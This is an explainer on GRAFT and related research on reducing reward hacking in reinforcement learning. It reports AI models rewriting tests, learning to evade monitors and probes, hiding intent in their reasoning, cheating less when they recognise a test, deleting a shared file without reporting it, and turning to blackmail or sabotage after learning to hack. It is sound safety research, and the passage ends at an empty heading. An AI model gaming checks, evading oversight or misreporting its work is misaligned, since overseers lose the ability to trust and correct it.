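# GRAFT: reducing reward hacking by localizing bad behavior instead of penalizing it

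## Reward hacking, monitors and what was published in October 2026

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning) is a method for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores of its attempts. It is meant for cases where the model can raise its score by cheating and the automatic check for cheating misses some of it. Ward, Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* on 12 October 2026. The AI company Anthropic presented it on its Alignment Science Blog on 19 October.

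Jake Ward and Shawn Hu are equal first authors, listed in random order. Their co-authors are Aria Wong, Nathan Hu, Bryce Woodworth, Alexander Matt Turner and Alex Cloud. The project ran under MATS, a research program that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, and MATS funded it. Turner, of the research organization FAR AI, and Cloud, of Anthropic, advised the project. Nathan Hu is at Stanford, and the other four authors are at MATS.

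Developers who catch a model cheating during training usually take points off its score. Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, leaves the score unchanged, confines what the model learns from the detected cheating to a small set of added parameters, and deletes those parameters when training ends. Ward and colleagues claim the remaining model has still improved at the intended task and cheats little or not at all, even in ways that the check for cheating never catches. Their evidence comes from models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, plus one 32-billion-parameter model trained on recordings of other models' work. These are small models by current commercial standards, and they say GRAFT often teaches the task less well than taking points off does.

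### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model's behavior depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model gains a great deal of knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Predicting text is a different skill from finishing a job, so developers add further stages. One of these is reinforcement learning, which suits work such as coding and mathematics, where a program can score the result.

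In each round of training, the model receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and works on it until it stops. The complete attempt, including any reasoning the model wrote out and any commands it ran, is called a trajectory. A scoring program assigns the trajectory a number, the reward, which might be 1 if the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. The training software then calculates, for every parameter, whether increasing or decreasing it slightly would make that trajectory more likely, and by how much. These directions and sizes make up the gradient. A parameter update changes each parameter slightly to make high-scoring trajectories more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts with the updated model.

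Developers often freeze the pretrained model's parameters and train only an adapter, a small set of new parameters attached to the model. Adapters are popular mainly because training them takes little compute, but it matters more for GRAFT that an adapter stays separate from the rest of the network. A developer can therefore remove it later and leave everything else as it was.

The raw reward is a poor guide to how hard an update should push. Passing the tests on an easy problem, which the model solves every time, is no reason to change anything, while a single success on a problem that usually defeats the model is worth learning from. GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, handles this by comparison. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and Ward and colleagues build on it. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and GRPO scores each attempt against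 the rest of its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. A positive advantage makes the trajectory more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's scores are, puts groups with large and small spreads on a common scale.

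Suppose the model attempts a hard problem four times, and only the last attempt passes the tests. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all four attempts had failed, or all four had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

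### How a reward goes wrong

The formula doesn't take into account how the fourth attempt passed. Suppose the model failed to solve the problem, opened the file that holds the tests and rewrote them so that they always report success. The scoring program would still assign a reward of 1, and the cheating attempt would get the advantage of +1.73. The update would push the model away from the three honest failures and make it slightly more likely to rewrite the tests the next time it met a hard problem.

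Reward hacking is earning a high training score in a way the developers did not intend, and a single instance is called a hack. It requires no bug in the training software. It arises from the gap between what developers want and what they can measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's parts) standing in for working code. A model that trains long enough on a stand-in has many chances to find a way to satisfy it without doing what the developers want.

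Developers improve rewards by patching the loopholes they find, for instance by keeping the tests where the model cannot edit them. But they can only close a loophole after noticing it, and more capable models find less obvious ones. Ward and colleagues take the view, common in the field, that nobody can specify a reward perfectly in practice. They cite theoretical work in which, in the worst case, even a slight error leads to arbitrarily bad behavior once a model optimizes hard enough.

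Reward hacking wastes training because the model gets better at passing tests without getting better at programming. Ward and colleagues also cite research suggesting that reward hacking learned in training can generalize to deception and sabotage. Cheating has already had consequences outside a test. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seems to have been to understand the benchmark's automatic scorer.

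### How often current models cheat

How often agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) cheat on ordinary work varies greatly by model. In December 2026, the AI safety and security company Gray Swan launched a public set of tests, one of which measures this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs with cheating for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 figures below also come from Faisal, and the others come from the tracker.

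| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The order near the top means little, because the confidence interval Faisal gives for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, overlaps with several neighbors. But the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be noise, and the models at the bottom usually cheat. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than rewriting a test. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

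Other tests found different rates of cheating in models of the same generation or slightly older. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five tried to break the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents in all. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Among agents who had seen a teammate cheat and get away with it, 94% cheated. The same models' cheating rates can therefore vary widely with what the prompt permits and what else the models have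 seen.

Models may also behave differently when a test is recognizable as one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and two days later peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, published a small experiment on it using a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting shortcut to see whether the model takes it. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate dropped to 7% when peralice added one line to the start of the prompt stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

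These findings come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, a fall from 34% to 7% is large, and Anthropic's own audits offer some support for it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and reasonably complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

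For a model like this, a low score on a public benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. The measured cheating rate also depends on the benchmark. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, but they cheat in roughly 10% and 30% of runs on a wider benchmark that peralice's group is building. I would not use the table to estimate how often models cheat in real use. It is even less informative about training, where a model makes far more attempts and each successful hack makes the next one more likely.

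### Monitors, penalties and filtering

Since developers cannot write a reward without loopholes, many add a monitor, an automatic check that reads a trajectory and flags it if it appears to contain a hack. A monitor can be as simple as a search for certain words or as elaborate as a second language model that judges the whole attempt. Its output is usually yes or no, and a trajectory without a flag may still contain a hack.

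Monitors miss some hacks because recognizing a hack can be hard even for a careful reader. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable, and instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect with certainty when a model uses one. This works for a benchmark but does not help with loopholes nobody knew about. In peralice's tests, the automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. On a quick reading, peralice mistook these for grader errors because the model's account of its work seemed sound. A closer look showed that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference mattered.

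When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may reflect an honest misunderstanding of the rules, but a monitor that relied on such answers would still miss hacks.

The kinds of hacks a monitor misses matter as much as how many it misses. If a monitor misses a random tenth of all hacks, every form of cheating carries a high risk of detection, and a model gains little by switching from one form to another. A monitor that catches every rewritten test but never flags a program with the expected answers typed into it might also miss a tenth of hacks at the start of training, but its misses follow a pattern that the model can learn. Ward and colleagues study monitors with this kind of blind spot. They call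 hacks of a form the monitor can flag detectable, and hacks of a form it never flags undetectable.

Developers usually use the flags in one of two ways. The first is a reward penalty, which subtracts points from a flagged trajectory's score. In the example with four attempts, a penalty of 2 points would change the cheating attempt's reward from 1 to −1. Its advantage would fall from +1.73 to −1.73, and the advantage of each of the three honest failures would rise to +0.58. The update would push the model away from rewriting tests and, as a side effect, slightly toward the honest attempts, although none of them solved the problem.

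The alternative is data filtering, in which the developers drop flagged trajectories and train on the rest. In the example, removing the cheating attempt leaves three rewards of 0, so the model isn't updated. Filtering also works outside reinforcement learning, when a model learns by imitating a fixed set of recorded attempts. The developers remove the flagged recordings before training begins.

Both uses depend on the flag. An undetectable hack is neither penalized nor filtered out, so it keeps its full reward and the model keeps learning from it.

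## What happens when detected cheating is penalized

A reward penalty makes the reward depend on what the monitor flags. On a problem the model cannot solve, an honest attempt gets no reward and the penalty cancels the gain from a detectable hack, so an undetectable hack gets the most reward. Training with a penalty can therefore teach the model to hack in ways its monitor misses. Ward and colleagues call a model that has learned to do this a monitor-exploiting policy.

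The developers may not notice if the model switches to undetectable hacks, because flags become rare and the reward looks healthy, just as they would if the model had stopped hacking. Without the penalty, the developers could at least have seen from the continued flags that the environment had a loophole.

A larger penalty helps against some monitor errors and does nothing about others. Let $R$ be the extra reward for passing the tests, $P$ the penalty, and $m$ the probability that the monitor misses a given form of hack. On average, a hack of that form earns this much more than an honest failure:

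$$\text{gain from hacking} = R - (1 - m)P$$

If the monitor misses a random tenth of hacks, $m$ is 0.1, and the gain turns negative once the penalty exceeds about 1.11 times $R$. If the monitor never flags a particular form of hack, $m$ is 1 for that form, so the penalty term disappears and the gain stays at $R$ however large the penalty is.

A penalty can still work when the monitor misses some hacks. Training only reinforces behavior that the model tries, so the model cannot learn an undetectable hack it never tries. A correct solution also earns $R$, so on problems the model can solve, training can reinforce honest work instead of hacking. Whether a penalty backfires depends on the model, the problems and the monitor. It has backfired in some experiments and worked in others.

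### Models trained against AI judges

The best-known case of a penalty backfiring comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they act. A second model read this reasoning, and the researchers penalized signs of cheating in it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Countdown-Code* that the trained model kept hacking at high rates while hiding its intent. Rogero concludes that automated reading of a model's reasoning helps developers find hacks, but that using it in the training signal can make the reasoning less informative.

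*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) measured how quickly a model can learn to fool a judge. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each answer was correct. In these runs, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

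Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward continued to rise. One behavior that fooled the judge appeared in about 90% of attempts when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The researchers averaged eight votes from the judge on each answer. Averaging evens out random errors but not the ones a judge makes consistently, and the model could still exploit those.

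This test was harsher than a penalty because the judge's verdict made up nearly the whole reward, whereas a penalty only subtracts from the original reward. The result shows that a capable model can find a judge's consistent errors and exploit them in almost every attempt, but not that a penalty added to ordinary tests would fail as badly. Kenton and colleagues found a partial remedy in also training the model as a critic that argues against each solution. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7% and held up through much more training, but without a word limit, the critic soon learned to exploit the judge too.

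### A benchmark where penalties often worked

The strongest evidence for penalties comes from *Steering RL Training* by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025). Aria Wong later co-authored the GRAFT paper. They trained Qwen3-4B, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A correct solution earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. The prompt gave the name of the function that would run the tests. The model could cheat by defining its own function with that name, which would overwrite the real one and could accept any answer.

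Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, at step 200, it hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

Wong, Engels and Nanda compared three countermeasures, running each version three times. The first was a 3-point penalty, equal to the reward for a correct solution. The second was data filtering, which they call screening. The third was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction encouraging hacking to the prompt during training and drops it afterwards.

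With a monitor that made no errors, the penalty held hacking at about 0% and filtering allowed 0.9%. Models trained with either method solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Filtering allowed slightly more hacking because it removes successful hacks without discouraging anything. Attempts to overwrite the tests stayed in the training data if they did not count as full hacks, and these attempts became more common.

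Khalifa and colleagues got a similar result with a different task and a 7-billion-parameter model. The model solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by editing the files that checked its answers, so a simple comparison of the files caught every hack. Without a penalty, the trained model hacked in 96% of cases. Adding a penalty reduced hacking to below 20%, and honest performance continued to improve. The penalties were mild, since a caught hack still earned between 0.25 and 0.75 points while an honest failure earned nothing. A plausible reason they worked anyway is that honest success earned a full point.

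In *Steering RL Training*, a more accurate monitor did not always prevent more hacking. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was only 80% accurate during training, yet with a penalty it held hacking to 0% in all three runs. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, made by flipping a random tenth of the correct verdicts, did worse. One of its three penalty runs ended in hacking, which put the average hacking rate at 15%.

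That failed run follows the arithmetic above. A caught hack earned 0.5 points and a missed one earned 3.5, so the average hack earned

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest failure earned only 0.5. Under the formula, any penalty above 3.33 points would have removed the advantage, and the researchers suggest 4. But a larger penalty also takes more points from honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake.

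A language-model judge often flagged honest work as cheating. Its accuracy dropped to about 50% during training, though it still caught 85% to 95% of hacks. Penalizing the work it flagged protected against hacking, but the model learned noticeably less programming. Accuracy combines missed hacks, which let cheating through, with false alarms, which penalize honest work. This may be why accuracy correlated strongly with how well the models learned to program (0.75 for penalties) but had no statistically significant relationship with hacking.

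Across all monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four filtering runs but only one penalty run. Filtering did have an advantage of about 2.3 percentage points in programming performance at equal monitor accuracy. Inoculation prompting gave partial protection that varied greatly between runs, and the most protective prompt also hurt performance the most. With three runs per version, the exact ranking is uncertain, but penalties clearly did not usually backfire.

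### The follow-up with three environments

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) repeated the programming experiment with ten runs per setting and 400 training steps instead of 200, and got different results. When a standard probe or judge supplied the penalty, most runs still ended in hacking, and the resulting models were far worse at programming than a model trained without the loophole.

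The monitors probably explain much of the difference. In the 2025 study, the probe's training data included examples of the same hack, and the judge's instructions listed overwriting the evaluation function as something to look for. In the follow-up, the standard probe was trained on examples of deception and flattery in unrelated settings, and the judge's instructions described reward hacking only in general terms. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from the environment itself, it suppressed hacking again, although on a somewhat easier set of problems. Penalties therefore worked best when the developers already knew about the loophole, and in that case they also have the best chance of closing it.

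The follow-up also compared random errors with blind spots. Simulated monitors with random errors and accuracies of 70% and 90% did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. This result is the most direct support for the argument against penalties. It also means that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

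Real monitors got worse as training went on. In the first three runs against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then showed the same attempts to three other judges not used in training, whose accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who kept a second judge in reserve to audit the finished model would have missed much of the same cheating. When penalties were based on a probe, the model first found hacks that the probe already missed, and later its internal activity also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. Filtering with a probe prevented this shift but did not stop the model from using such hacks.

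Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but made the model more likely to evade the probes. Light or infrequent penalties failed because hacking still increased the model's reward, and the model had no need to evade detection. In the most extreme setting, the penalty grew with the monitor's score and had twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up returning only wrong answers.

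Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. Expected rewards may explain the difference. Wong and colleagues estimate that with a 90%-accurate monitor, an honest attempt earns about 1.25 points on average if the model solves 35% of problems, compared with 0.8 for a hack. On the same assumptions, the two earn equal rewards at a solve rate of 20%, about where the model began on the hard set. GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so training still favors hacking on any individual problem that the model almost never solves.

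Wong and colleagues applied these findings to two other environments. In one, the model answered patients' medical questions and could earn partial credit by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggested. In the other, it wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing details. They made the monitors more sensitive, replaced hard problems with easier ones and used a more capable judge. For probes, they replaced penalties with filtering.

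In the medical environment, the improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a loophole-free environment, with no loss of performance. The improved probe reduced hacking almost as much but lowered performance by 1.2 points. In the biography environment, the improved judge suppressed hacking completely, a reduction of 86.2 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

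The biographies were still less accurate than those produced after training without the loophole. With the improved judge, the checking system could confirm 32% of the claims in an average biography, compared with 11% after training without a monitor and 49% after training without the loophole. The changes were made together, so the penalty explains only part of the improvement. Even so, the two judge results rule out the strong version of the argument, that penalizing detected hacks always leads to undetected ones.

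### Why hidden cheating matters beyond the task

Learning to cheat on programming tests can make a model misbehave in other settings too, so hidden hacks are more serious than a loss of programming ability. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and other Anthropic researchers trained models on programming environments with loopholes, then tested them in unrelated situations. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

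Independent work has reproduced the basic effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and hinted at the available hacks in the prompt. They then measured misalignment in other scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor the model. In another, it could invent a violation of financial rules and blame a colleague. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The hints make this hacking less natural than hacking a model discovers alone, but the comparison between hacking and non-hacking runs is good.

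A developer using penalties risks ending up with a model that has learned to hack, and perhaps acquired these broader tendencies, in a training run that appears free of hacking. An accurate penalty can prevent this. *Steering RL Training* notes that in Anthropic's experiments, penalties based on a perfect monitor also reduced the spread to other misbehavior. Jose and Stastny did not penalize hacking, so their results don't show whether hacking that survives an imperfect penalty spreads to other misbehavior in the same way.

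### How often penalties backfire in real training

Nobody has published a good estimate of how often penalties produce policies that exploit the monitor. Ward and colleagues chose environments and monitors in which this happens, and they say they did not measure how often it happens in practice. Wong and colleagues' environments are closer to ordinary training, but they studied one small model that answered without written reasoning, and they used loopholes they could check exactly. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, state as a general fact that countermeasures during training encourage models to obfuscate their hacking, but their own work is about predicting when detectable hacking will take over a training run.

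Reports from commercial developers provide only limited evidence. Alibaba's Qwen Team reported in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that many new ways of hacking emerged late in reinforcement learning. The team added a rule that blocked the offending actions and told the model they were blocked. Through manual inspection, the team found that this effectively eliminated the hacking. According to Rogero, another Qwen paper found that monitoring and penalizing specific patterns of activity reduces hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Neither result includes a rate for undetected hacks, and people reading trajectories can also miss them.

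Measuring that rate requires a reliable check that is independent of the monitor. A benchmark with planted loopholes, such as Efroni's, has one. In commercial training, a developer who had such a check for every attempt would normally use it as the reward, so the harm from penalties is hardest to measure in the environments where it might be greatest.

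## The two earlier ideas GRAFT combines

Penalties and filtering use a monitor's flag to change what a model learns, but the flag can also determine which part of the network learns. This second use is gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a general way to confine an ability to a known region of a network. GRAFT also draws on methods that deliberately supply an unwanted behavior during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it, and then withdraw it afterwards.

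### Choosing which parameters an example can change

In ordinary training, each example can change every trainable parameter. Gradient routing multiplies the example's gradient by a mask before the update. In its simplest form, the update to a parameter $\theta_j$ is

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \sum_i m_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \theta_j}$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, which is higher when the model does worse, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The new part is the mask $m_{ij}$, which controls how example $i$ changes parameter $j$. A value of 1 gives ordinary training, 0 prevents any change, and a negative value pushes the parameter the opposite way. Developers choose the masks using whatever labels they have, such as the topic of a document.

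The mask changes only the update. The model still uses all its parameters to process the example, including those the example cannot change. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks one step earlier than the formula suggests. They masked the signals that flow backward between layers, which the software uses to compute each parameter's gradient.

They first tried the method on a small network that compresses an image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other half. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This split does not happen by default, since even a network trained on only one group of digits usually encodes the other group well enough to reconstruct it.

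### Expand, route, ablate

To remove an ability from a language model, Cloud and colleagues use a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They expand the network by adding new neurons to some layers. During training, they route text about the unwanted subject so that it updates the new neurons but not the original ones in those layers. They then ablate (delete) the new neurons, hoping the ability disappears with them.

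In their main test, a model with 28 million parameters learned to write children's stories, and the unwanted subject was trees. About 20% of the stories mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers. For words such as "tree", they gave the original neurons in those layers a negative mask, so training worked against learning the subject there. Training on common words such as "the" updated the whole model as usual. After deleting the added neurons, they repaired some of the damage with a few training steps on 64 stories without trees.

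When the researchers labeled every tree story, training a new model without those stories was the most robust way to remove the ability. When they labeled only some of them, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more of the ability than filtering out the labeled stories did, but the ablated model wrote worse on other subjects. Given an opening about a kind girl named Lily, one ablated model continued with "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty."

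### Absorption

An unlabeled tree story updates the original neurons under both methods. To explain the advantage over filtering, Cloud and colleagues proposed an effect they call absorption. The new neurons first learn features from labeled examples, and these features are useful for the whole subject. The new neurons are also active on unlabeled examples, so they already help the model predict those examples. This leaves a smaller error to correct, so there is less pressure on the original neurons to learn the same features.

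A comparison with DEMix, another modular design, supports this account. DEMix gives each category of text its own module and switches off the others, so the module for tree stories is off during unlabeled tree stories and can't absorb anything from them. Deleting that module removed nothing useful unless the researchers had labeled every tree story.

Absorption can also extend beyond what the developers label. Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a 303-million-parameter model's internal state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Sacramento" and "Los", none of which the researchers had routed.

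They also routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the target neurons initially raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text and 1.69 on a set of biology texts, so the damage was not limited to biology. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on web text, followed by two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. The biology figure was almost the same, at 0.17, when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

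In the virology experiment, gradient routing localized a broad subject from a short list of words. The experiment also showed that deletion is risky, because the model needed repair before the benefit was visible.

### An agent that could see when the labels were missing

The closest precedent for GRAFT is a reinforcement learning experiment in the same paper. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a 5-by-5 grid. Each episode ended when the agent reached one of two randomly placed squares. The researchers wanted it to reach the one called Diamond and not the one called Ghost. The network that chose the moves had only 273,000 parameters, according to Ward and colleagues.

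The training software could identify the square the agent reached only if that square was under oversight. Otherwise, it recorded only that the agent had reached one of the two squares. Each square had the same independent chance of being under oversight, which the researchers varied and called the oversight level. The agent's input included the oversight status of each square, so the agent could learn to behave differently where nobody could check the result.

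One baseline worked like a reward penalty, giving −1 for reaching a Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other special square. The agent learned to exploit the monitoring by avoiding Ghosts under oversight and heading for one without oversight whenever it was closer than the Diamond. Another baseline discarded the episodes with an unknown ending. It failed to learn the shortest route to the Diamond at oversight levels below 40%, however long it trained, because the remaining episodes were not a representative sample.

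For gradient routing, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for either square. The network had one module for each kind of square and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the software could identify the square, only the matching module learned from the episode, and the gate learned to select that module. When it couldn't, the whole network learned as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the Diamond module.

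The resulting agent did better than both baselines at low oversight levels and achieved some success even at 1%. At 5%, it performed about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight. Routing and the gate were both necessary. Without the gate, the modules began to specialize early in training, but on average this effect faded. Without routing, they did not specialize reliably.

The researchers also compared the agent with one whose training data always identified the final square. To offset this advantage, they gave it fewer episodes. At 10% oversight, this fully labeled agent needed three to four times as many training steps to match gradient routing, but with enough training it scored about 0.2 points higher per episode. The Diamond module almost never headed for a Ghost, but it would walk onto one that lay on the shortest path to the Diamond.

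That last mistake is an example of a more general problem with deletion. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding a route to a square, from a disposition, the part of the network that determines whether the agent goes there. Honest and harmful behavior often need the same capabilities, so it may be easier to isolate the disposition. But once the developers delete it, the rest of the network may badly handle situations that the deleted part used to handle.

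The missing labels in this experiment were also easier to handle than a monitor's blind spot would be. A Ghost without oversight was otherwise the same as one with it, so what the Ghost module learned from labeled visits applied directly to unlabeled ones. The hacks a monitor never flags may have less in common with those it does flag.

### Removing knowledge when some labels are wrong

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) later tested the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, aiming to keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model even when a developer cannot find all the dangerous documents. They made two changes. First, they applied the masks directly to the parameters, as in the formula above, which disrupts the rest of the network less and lets less unwanted information into it. Second, they also switched off the removable parameters while the model processed text they were confident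 was harmless, which trains the model to work without those parameters before they are deleted.

They first trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They then left some of the Spanish text unlabeled and measured leakage, meaning how much of the unlabeled Spanish ended up in the parameters they kept.

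With 20% of the Spanish unlabeled, the model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000, which gives

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

For filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. It also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny.

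Shilov and colleagues then looked for absorption directly by measuring gradient sizes. Spanish text, treated as unlabeled, produced much larger relative updates in the Spanish parameters than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. But the parameters they kept received updates of similar size from both languages, which fits poorly with the low leakage. They suggest that an update's direction matters as well as its size, but they did not measure direction.

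The second test used realistic labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, gradient routing left less knowledge of biology than filtering out the biology articles did. It also beat a stricter filter that removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science too. Gradient routing needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

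The removal was also hard to reverse. The researchers retrained each model on biology until it did as well as one trained on all of Wikipedia. This took 350 steps after either gradient routing or strict filtering, but only 50 after a standard method that removes knowledge from an already trained model.

### Removable modules in models of up to 5 billion parameters

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. A developer might want to give virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory but not to the general public. Training a separate model for each kind of customer would be extremely expensive, so the researchers trained one model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. They called the method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

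Their main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated the module for that subject, and updated the rest of the model half the time. The researchers let some of the learning spread to the rest of the model because this makes the model better at the subject when the module is on. On a fifth of the batches of general text, they switched on a random module so that the model would work with or without it.

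The researchers expressed performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. With complete labels, GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the training computation. However, so did the simpler method of training a model without the sensitive subjects and then adding a small adapter for each one.

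With half of the data unlabeled, GRAM reduced the average ratio on the removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering and the simpler adapters reached only 0.85. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption, but they say nobody has confirmed this directly. A ratio of 0.60 still leaves a lot of predictive ability, though the researchers think much of it, at least in small models, comes from general knowledge of language.

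GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between the full model and the reduced one widened with size. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and one of the 5-billion-parameter results did not fit the trend. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, has not tested GRAM in a production training pipeline or applied it to any Claude model. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation would persist through later stages of training such as reinforcement learning.

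These experiments are good evidence that gradient routing tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because in both follow-ups the researchers trained the network from scratch on a fixed set of texts. A model trained with reinforcement learning produces its own training data, and it can shift toward whatever the monitor misses.

### Supplying the bad behavior, then withdrawing it

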